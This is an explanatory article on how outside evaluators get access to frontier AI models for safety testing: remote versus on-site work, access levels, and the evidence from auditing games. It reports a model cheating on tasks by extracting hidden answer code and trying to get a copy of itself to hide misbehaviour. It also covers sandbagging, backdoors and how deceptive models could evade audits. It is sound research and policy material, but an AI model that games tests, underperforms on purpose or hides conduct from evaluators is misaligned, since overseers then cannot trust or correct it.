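# On-Site and Remote Access for External Evaluators of Frontier AI Models

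## External evaluation of frontier models and why access is disputed

In external evaluation of frontier AI models, organisations other than the developers test the most capable AI systems. The evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for unintended behaviour, such as deceiving the people in charge. Evaluators with remote access work from their own offices and reach the model over a network, while those with on-site access work on premises, and usually on equipment, that the developer controls. Developers and evaluators disagree about how much outsiders should see, largely because thorough testing often requires material that the developer wants to keep secret.

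### What there is to test

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at the leading edge of capability. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce text in response. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the product of training, from the system that a company builds around it with a user interface, filters and data sources. One model can be used in many systems, and the risks differ from system to system.

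A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer. Some companies, including China's DeepSeek, publish their weights for download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access through an API, a network interface that lets users send inputs to a model on the developer's computers and get outputs back.

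A model turns input into output through many layers of calculation, and the intermediate values are called its internal activations. Ordinary API users never see them. Many current models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Developers often hide this text from the public.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. These trained refusals are one kind of safeguard, and filters on inputs and outputs are another. A safeguard can hide a capability without removing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the developers' industry body, acknowledges that such training often changes a model only shallowly and leaves the harmful capability accessible. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do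 therefore ask for a version with the safeguards off.

### One evaluation, from request to report

On 26 June 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

OpenAI gave METR API access to two versions of the model, the final one and a "railfree" one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running the model as an agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks.

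METR then began running the model on a suite of software tasks to measure its "50% time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. Cheating spoiled the measurement. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden methods instead of solving the problem. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same agent software.

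The horizon estimate then depended heavily on how to score those attempts. METR's standard method counts them as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.

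METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's risk policy. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

METR relied on OpenAI even more for information about the model's behaviour. OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught such overt misconduct, it would probably catch worse. But a later model with a cleaner record might be better behaved or might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine which,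 since doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and as a last step OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions at their request. METR also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the evaluation should not be mistaken for formal oversight.

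### Who evaluates, and what they look for

The field is small. These are the organisations that appear most often:

- METR measures what agents can do on their own and, more recently, whether anyone would detect and contain them if they acted against human intentions. METR lives on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them.
- Apollo Research, another independent group, specialises in scheming, its word for a model covertly pursuing goals that its developer does not share.
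- SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.
- Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by the count that Hurel and colleagues give.
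- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the government turned its mandate towards national security, including weaknesses and hidden backdoors in the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

External evaluators run a few kinds of tests. A dangerous capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in a field such as biological weapons or hacking, so the evaluator tries hard to draw the ability out. A propensity evaluation measures whether a model tends to deceive, flatter, sabotage, or game the scoring without being asked to. In safeguard testing, the evaluator attacks the model's protections with the tricks a malicious user would try. A human uplift study measures how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task in practice.

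These families of tests require different kinds of access from the developer. Evaluators want the safeguards off when they test capabilities, but safeguard testing requires them to be in place, in roughly the form users will encounter. A propensity test is hard to interpret without the model's chain of thought, because the same output may come from an honest mistake or from an attempt to game the test.

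Some outside assessments do not involve running the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes work that only confirms what the developer has done, such as repeating a test whose result fell close to a danger threshold, or checking whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes. It contrasts this with open-ended testing by the outsider's own methods, and with cases where a developer hires outsiders for expertise it lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders. Hurel and colleagues believe commercial pressure makes such blind spots more likely, even where the developer means well.

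### From the 2023 pilots to evaluators inside companies

The practice started informally. In early 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In the magazine interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, the team's leader, Barnes, said that AI systems would probably become very dangerous at some point. She wanted someone to check whether they were safe before anyone built them, and certainly before they had access to the internet and were out in the world. The team concentrated on autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and keep going without human help.

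According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but no means of fine-tuning them, and ARC found them ineffective at the task in preliminary experiments. ARC did not have the final version, and its early tests somewhat understated what the released model could do. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the team's fuller account of its twelve test tasks, includes a comparison in which the released GPT-4 completed a few tasks that the early version had not.

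The team became METR in December 2023, and METR later objected to calling the pilots audits. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect the decision to release. METR also said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

Testing over an API before release then became more regular, although not at once. The dated list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has nothing between March 2023 and August 2024. From then until September 2026 it has fourteen entries, eleven of them in partnership with the developer. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without the companies' involvement because the weights were public. Governments joined in too. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US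 institute in August 2024, and that November the US and UK institutes released a first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported. By 2025 the problem of the missing final version had eased, at least at OpenAI: in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the company answered that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training.)

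Since late 2025, some evaluators have had more than API access. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report using unpublished internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). By October 2026, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic.

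### The dispute over access

Developers worry most about theft. Hurel and colleagues, whose paper had Google's support, write that a criminal or hostile state could steal weights, training data, and details of the model's architecture through an evaluator. Someone with deep enough access could also tamper with the model. Losing weights is especially serious because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Evaluators are obvious targets, and in August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public-facing systems. The key was only for public models, and METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but the incident makes developers' caution easier to understand.

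Protecting trade secrets is a separate concern, even when the evaluator is honest. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as commercial secrets and withholds its model architecture even from the METR staff in its offices, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. The Frontier Model Forum proposes giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and only after they prove they can protect it.

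Evaluators reply that the minimum access developers usually grant cannot support the conclusions people want to draw. Brundage and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside access is often limited to black-box use of an API, where the evaluator sees only outputs, and is granted at the developer's discretion. Even this limited access is unreliable. Companies update a model partway through an evaluation, which invalidates earlier results, or switch to a weaker or compressed version without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded. Low rate limits also slow the work severely.

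The deeper objection to API-only access is that negative results are hard to interpret. If an evaluator using an API gets a model to produce a working cyberattack, the model clearly has that ability. If the attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, the evaluator may have prompted it badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluator often cannot tell which from outputs alone. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) reports that studies on open models have found access to weights and internal states the most useful for uncovering sandbagging and other hidden problems, but that no external evaluator had yet tried this on a closed model.

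More access would not fix every weakness in external evaluation, because some of them lie in the science. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss-of-control risks, said it was very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more as testing moves from a single model to a system and then to many agents working together. A developer can therefore fairly ask what a given piece of secret information would add.

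Often, though, evaluators need the very information that companies want to keep secret. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that information which companies consider crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, for example, METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids training against the chain of thought, meaning that it does not penalise a model for what it writes there. A model penalised in this way might learn to hide its intentions. To verify OpenAI's practice, an outsider would have to examine how the company trains its models, and training methods are among developers' most closely guarded secrets.

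There is no agreed standard for how much access is enough, so the company that owns the model mostly decides case by case. In November 2026, OpenAI promised four outside groups "deep access", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the terms itself.

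The dispute also concerns concentrated power. Security measures that exclude outsiders leave no one to oversee the insiders, and in the extreme case only a company's leadership can say what its models do. Hurel and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

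## Where the evaluator works, where the weights sit, and how deep the access goes

A developer and an external evaluator have to agree on whether the evaluator works on-site or remotely, where the weights sit during the tests, how far the evaluator may look inside the model, and what the developer will disclose about how it built the model. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, OpenAI could have changed any one of these terms without changing the others.

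### Four terms that vary separately

An evaluator can work in its own office, in the developer's building, or at a third site such as a university. Large models run in data centres, so even an evaluator at the developer's headquarters usually reaches the model over a network, though it is the developer's own. Who controls the evaluator's computer often matters more than where the evaluator works, because whoever controls it decides what software runs on it and what the evaluator can copy.

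The model's weights can stay on the developer's servers, run inside protected hardware, or be copied to another organisation. The developer has to trust someone else to guard them only in the last case.

**Depth of access** is what the evaluator can see and change in the model. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into which part of the model is concerned, what people may do with it, and who may do it. The possible actions include sampling outputs, inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying. Permission for one action does not include permission for the others. For example, a customer who uses a company's fine-tuning service changes a model's weights without seeing them.

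**Information about the model.** *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. Without this information, deep access to the model can be nearly useless. For example, fine-tuning a large model well depends on settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months finding, and an evaluator who lacks them has to find them again. A developer can also share information without giving any new access to the model, as happened in METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report. METR later ran a pilot with four companies and listed more direct access to non-public information among the pilot's main improvements on earlier work.

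The term "white-box" often conflates depth of access to a model with information about it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses it to cover the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. Hurel and colleagues include the training data. A narrower meaning, full use of the weights and internal states, is easier to work with because access to documents and data can then be negotiated separately.

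### The three access levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common scale for access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They treat model access, information and time as separate dimensions, then combine them into three levels, each including the access granted at the level below.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities.

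Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access. The evaluator can query the model before release, read its chain of thought, and switch the filters on and off. The developer also provides checkpoints from during training and a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse requests. The evaluator learns which topics the developer excluded from the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, and what the system prompt says (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's input). The evaluator also receives a summary of the developer's own test results. The work lasts at least 20 business days.

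AL2 is grey-box. The evaluator can now fine-tune the model on any data, see log-probabilities, change how the model picks among likely tokens, and see how the filters responded to each input and output. The developer describes its own evaluation methods in detail and discloses non-public settings, such as how it connects the model to tools. The minimum time stays the same.

AL3 is white-box. The evaluator can view and change activations and compute gradients, which show how a small change in an internal value would affect the output. It can write its own loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, to train the model towards a goal it chooses. It can test the filters separately from the model. The developer provides full internal test reports with transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and its rules on which employees can access the system. The evaluator gets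 more than 20 business days.

On this scale, much seemingly privileged access is still black-box. METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and could see the raw chain of thought. Both went well beyond what paying customers get, but they still belong to AL1. Evaluations can also fall below AL1 in how much time evaluators get. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

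Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may offer different levels of access on different dimensions. A developer worried about trade secrets could give access to the model's internals but share little about its training. But they do not think access on one dimension can replace access on another. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the entire training dataset. More information also does little to help an evaluator who has no time to read it.

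The levels are based on public accounts of past evaluations, so companies may in practice be granting more or less access than the scale assumes. Kembery and colleagues had already warned that a single "spectrum" of access can mislead, since usefulness does not rise evenly from one component to the next. They also pointed out that access to one component can reveal another. For example, an evaluator who collects enough log-probabilities may be able to work out features of the model's architecture that the developer never meant to share.

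### RUSI's seven access types

Hurel and colleagues, writing in May 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopt the same three levels but sort access by the kind of material that the evaluator handles:

- Query and inference covers what the model produces in response to prompts. Final answers and refusals belong to AL1, logits and the raw chain of thought to AL2, and raw activations to AL3.
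- Read access to model internals means looking at activations, weights and architecture, in part at AL2 and in full at AL3.
- Write access to model internals means changing them. It begins with fine-tuning at AL2 and extends at AL3 to direct changes to weights, activations and safety controls.
- Configuration covers the settings around the model. AL1 brings basic documentation, AL2 the system prompt, and AL3 the full deployment settings.
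- Training and evaluation data runs from minimal documentation at AL1, through evaluation results at AL2, to the training data itself at AL3.
- Environment and scaffolding covers the tools, network connections and filters attached to the model. The ability to run code comes in at AL2.
- Compute and inference infrastructure covers the servers and networks that the model runs on, and starts at AL2.

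Separating read from write access is useful because an evaluator with read-only access cannot tamper with the model. The boundaries are not settled, though. The same paper lists six types in its summary but has eight rows in its risk matrix, including a separate row for evaluation data.

The two schemes also differ in what each level includes. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put both in AL2. A contract that specified only "AL1 access" would leave unclear whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning, on which much of the testing for deception depends. Until the labels are standardized, an agreement is safer if it lists each item the evaluator can access.

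None of the seven types concerns where the evaluator sits, and neither do the three levels.

### The arrangements compared

The table lists seven arrangements, some in use and some only proposed. "Feasible depth" means the depth of access an arrangement could support if the developer agreed, which is often more than developers grant.

| Arrangement | Where the evaluator works | Who holds the weights | Whose machine the evaluator uses | Feasible depth |
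|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Its own office | Developer | Its own | Black-box, with some grey-box functions where the API sells them, such as fine-tuning |
| Privileged API, with safeguards off or chain of thought visible | Its own office | Developer | Its own | Black-box as usually granted; grey-box or white-box if the developer builds the functions |
| Locked-down laptop as a remote terminal | Wherever the developer allows | Developer | A laptop locked to the developer's requirements | Black-box to white-box, depending on the software at the other end |
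| Company premises | Developer's building | Developer | Usually the developer's | Black-box to white-box |
| Air-gapped room | A guarded room, at the developer's or a third site | Whoever runs the isolated computers, normally the developer | One that stays in the room | Black-box to white-box, if the isolated computers can run the model |
| Secure enclave | Its own office or elsewhere | Developer, with a working copy inside protected hardware | Its own, to send tests and receive results | Black-box to white-box in principle, within the tests that the parties have approved |
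| Weights copied to a government facility | The facility | Developer and government | The government's | Black-box to white-box, if the developer also supplies the software to run the model |

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed a locked-down laptop in a post on the forum LessWrong. It doesn't fit the usual division between on-site and remote access, because the evaluator may be at home while using a machine the developer controls. The laptop's operating system does little except confirm the user's identity and open a protected connection to the developer's research software. The laptop has no USB port, printer output or video connection. The evaluator can read the screen and type, so they can take information out only as fast as they can write notes. The developer can also monitor for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely.

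This protects a model's weights much better than its training methods. A large model has many billions of weights, too many to copy from a screen by hand, but a training method may fit on one page, which the user could photograph outside a guarded room. Volkov and colleagues therefore call the laptop a softer measure than a sealed room. They also suggest placing sealed rooms in universities and in cities with many AI researchers, so a sealed room need not be on the developer's premises.

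### Two hard cases

An evaluator can do white-box work over a network by writing a program that reads the model's activations or computes gradients. The evaluator sends the program to the developer, whose servers run it on the real weights and return the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, meaning that the evaluator can run any white-box procedure without handling the weights. In one version, the evaluator first develops a test on a mock model and mock data, with full access to both, and then submits the finished test to run on the real model.

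This is remote white-box access, with the weights kept on the developer's servers. The data returned to the evaluator can still reveal the weights. Within a layer, the model multiplies incoming values by weights and adds up the products. Someone who records the incoming values and the resulting sums for enough different inputs can solve for the weights as in a set of simultaneous equations. Keeping the weights file on the server therefore keeps the weights secret only if the interface also restricts what it returns. However, Casper and colleagues think that handing over a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm.

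An evaluator with on-site black-box access works at the developer's headquarters on a company computer and may only type prompts. The evaluator sees no more of the model than they would through an API, and may get less done, since the company's machine may not run their own testing software. Any benefit of being on site comes from talking to staff or reading documents that the company will not send out. Even that depends on what the company permits, as the limits on METR's staff at Anthropic show.

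Terms that sound like places can hide whether an evaluator worked on site or remotely. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* defines clean rooms as "physically or logically isolated digital environments", so an evaluator who used a "clean room" may have worked behind a guarded door or logged in from home.

### Does deep access require presence?

A developer that wants evaluators on its premises could argue as follows:

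1. Some risks cannot be ruled out without deep access to the model.
2. Deep access exposes the weights, or data from which someone could rebuild them.
3. The weights must not leave the developer's control.
4. No remote interface yet offers deep access while keeping the weights safe.
5. Evaluators who need deep access must therefore work on the developer's premises.

Premise 1 concerns today's testing methods, and evaluators themselves assert it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well throughout it, and that external evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access. Better black-box methods might later weaken the premise, but a developer who accepts it concedes a point in the evaluators' favour.

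Premise 2 is true of only some interfaces. A service that returns every layer's inputs and sums reveals a great deal, while one that runs an approved test and returns a single score reveals very little. The developer decides which to build, although the mathematics limits how much detail an interface can safely return.

Premise 3 is a developer's choice, and there are good reasons for it. Volkov and colleagues describe two cases in which companies shared weights with outsiders. Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers and partners, and the weights were on a public message board a week after the announcement. Mistral reportedly shared a large model with a few other firms, and an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024. The Mistral release was for product development rather than testing, but an evaluator's copy could leak in the same way. Still, nothing technical prevents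 a developer from sending a copy to a well-guarded government facility if it decides the risk is worth taking.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which describes today's tools and holds only for the deepest access. In 2024, Casper and colleagues called designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface an open research problem. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues judged that enclaves and related cryptographic tools still had to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone could rely on them at scale. But companies have already offered forms of grey-box access, including fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling, through ordinary APIs, and Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". Developers therefore cannot cite technical limits as a reason to refuse log-probabilities to a remote evaluator.

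Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that the evaluator needs a machine and a connection that the developer controls. That machine could be a locked-down laptop in the evaluator's office or a terminal in a sealed room at a university. The evaluator has to work in the company's own building only if the developer also refuses to trust such a machine anywhere else, which is again a choice.

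Working on site has practical advantages even when it isn't necessary. Casper and colleagues expect auditors in a secure room at the developer's site to work more flexibly and efficiently than they could through an API. White-box research involves a lot of improvisation, and an API supports only the operations its designers thought to include. This is a good reason to offer evaluators space on site, but it does not justify refusing deep access to those who cannot come.

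Much of the remaining disagreement is about trust in people. Developers already give their own researchers deep access under non-disclosure agreements, and Casper and colleagues suggest adapting those safeguards for auditors. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. But they doubt that a company could give auditors as strong an incentive to follow its security rules as it gives employees, unless the law backed those rules. If a developer lets its researchers work on model internals from a company laptop at home but will not lend an evaluator the same laptop, it objects to the evaluator, and better remote tools will not remove that objection.

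## What each depth of access can find

Developers take a security risk when they grant deeper access, so it matters how much more an evaluator finds with it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., January 2024) makes the best-known argument that queries alone are not enough. Researchers have since tested parts of that argument by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and counting how often investigators find it.

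### The case against query-only audits

A general-purpose model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box evaluator has to guess which ones matter. Those guesses tend to miss failures outside the usual test sets, such as backdoors. Querying a model can therefore prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out. Results also depend on how the evaluator words the questions, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its account of its reasoning often differs from the process that produced the answer. Casper and colleagues conclude that an audit meant to give strong assurance needs more than queries.

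They then describe what evaluators can do with access to a model's internals. With gradients, an evaluator can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of trying inputs blindly. An evaluator who can alter activations can sometimes provoke a failure without finding the input that would cause it. Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed. They also argue for giving evaluators information about how the developer built the model. For example, outsiders who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and they could hardly have found it by querying a model.

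Query access and activation access provide different evidence about sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An evaluator who can only query a model can test whether it panders to conservatives and liberals by collecting its answers and looking for a slant. An evaluator with access to activations can also train a classifier to tell from the model's internal state which kind of user it is talking to. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, but this isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

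The paper acknowledges that gradient search works less well on text than on images, because text comes in separate tokens that an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount, and that some black-box attacks on language models were already competitive with white-box ones in 2024. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. Evaluators can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box methods without white-box access to the model they are testing.

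The blogger mathbabe, a practising auditor of algorithms, rejected the argument altogether in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The blogger wrote that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is an engineer's job. On this view, how a system reasons does not matter if it consistently passes a good battery of tests. Auditors also do not have to guess at inputs, because they can use a company's historical data to see how the system treated real people.

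This works well for software that scores patients or job applicants, where harms recur and leave records. A frontier model awaiting release has no record of public use, and the failures that worry evaluators most may be too rare to appear in one. The blogger is still right about the division of labour, because someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release doesn't need to know which part of the network is at fault. The case for white-box access in safety evaluations therefore has to rest on what it detects, with explanation as an added benefit.

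### A behaviour that appears once in a million inputs

The claim that queries cannot rule out a failure has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of the inputs it receives, and an evaluator draws n inputs at random from the same mix. Each input misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very close to e^(−np). With p at one in a million, the chances are as follows:

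| Random queries | Chance that every one misses the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 5% |

A service that handles 100 million requests a day would meanwhile produce the behaviour about 100 times a day.

If a model shows a behaviour with probability p on each query, an evaluator needs about 3/p queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a behaviour that appears once in a million queries, that is three million queries. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days to test the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Running three million queries in that time would take 300,000 a day, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer.

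Real evaluators choose their queries. An evaluator who suspects the right topic might write prompts that trigger the behaviour once in a thousand tries, and 3,000 queries would then give the same 95% chance of seeing it. Random testing takes more queries mostly because the evaluator doesn't know where to look. If the trigger is a secret phrase that nobody would type by accident, p is practically zero for ordinary inputs, and random testing will almost certainly miss the behaviour.

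With internal access, an evaluator can use gradients to improve each attempt based on the last, and activations may reveal that a model is representing a concept unrelated to the conversation. But the evaluator needs some idea of the bad behaviour before using gradients to search for it, and the search can still fail. Ruling the behaviour out would require a thorough account of the model's computations, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to produce one for a large model.

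### Hidden objectives and deliberate underperformance

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret flaw, and another group, which does not know the flaw, investigates. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in how training scores a model's answers. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

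The game showed that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but it is weak evidence about access. With four teams, nobody can separate the effect of a team's tools from that of its members' skill, and a team that fails with shallow access might also have failed with deep access. The organisers also cannot rerun the game with the same people and different tools, because those people already know the answer.

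*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a later game about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It had two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two that underperformed on certain tests and three that were honest. The blue team had to estimate the probability that each model was a sandbagger. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least 90% and each honest model no more than 50%, with evidence that a referee could follow.

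In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations, in this case one associated with deception. The team classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it named one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy.

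The second phase gave the blue team 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. The team then caught the sandbagger it had earlier recommended for deployment, and it cleared one honest model. But it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so its score rose only to two out of five, below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

The difference between one and two correct answers is too small to mean anything. The phases also don't cleanly compare shallow and deep access, because probes were available in the first phase and the team was already familiar with the models by the second. Taylor and colleagues rule out statistical conclusions from a single blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

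The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, where reading transcripts had failed. But they were also set off by harmless quirks of style that the red team had trained into some models. Because the signals conflicted, the blue team gave the probes little weight, although relying on them would have improved its predictions somewhat.

Fine-tuning worked better. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored every sandbagging model's full performance, although the blue team ran out of time to try this on all the tasks and the researchers confirmed some of the results only after the game. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

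That ambiguity is harmless for many capability evaluations. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do can train it on worked examples, over an API if necessary, and record its score afterwards, whether or not it was sandbagging before. This requires a correct example of the same task, since training on examples from other tasks did not work, and few people could write one for some dangerous tasks. Models with a planted flaw may also respond to training more readily than a model that came to underperform on its own.

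### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Contests between human teams are too slow and too few to compare many tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with a program. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all. The versions differed in how the model had learned the behaviour (from documents describing it or from example conversations) and in how strongly the researchers had trained it not to confess.

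The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
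| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Even in the best case, they did worse than the black-box tools in which a helper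 model wrote the prompts.

One of the behaviours resembles the rare trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Because the trigger appeared in the model's own output, the investigator did not have to search for it among a million inputs.

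Both kinds of access exposed a hidden bias against AI regulation. On one version of the model, chat alone revealed the bias in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, raised that to 8. An "activation oracle", a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. Two of the black-box tools reached 15.

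These results are strong evidence against the view that black-box methods are inherently too weak. They do not show that activations hold little information, because the investigator agent often failed to use what it had. In one case, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the agent still missed that the model was writing code rigged to pass the tests. A stronger agent or a human specialist might do better with the same data. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in shallow access being enough, although the team has released its models and code for others to check.

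"Black-box" access in this study also goes beyond a chat interface, because the three best tools require control over the format of the model's input or the start of its answer. An evaluator with limited bargaining power might gain more by asking for that control than by asking for activations, and the developer would not have to expose any internals.

Neither kind of access worked well on the hardest targets, which were the models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a future model hides a flaw as well as these did, today's investigators may not find it even with deeper access.

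### Models that recognise a test

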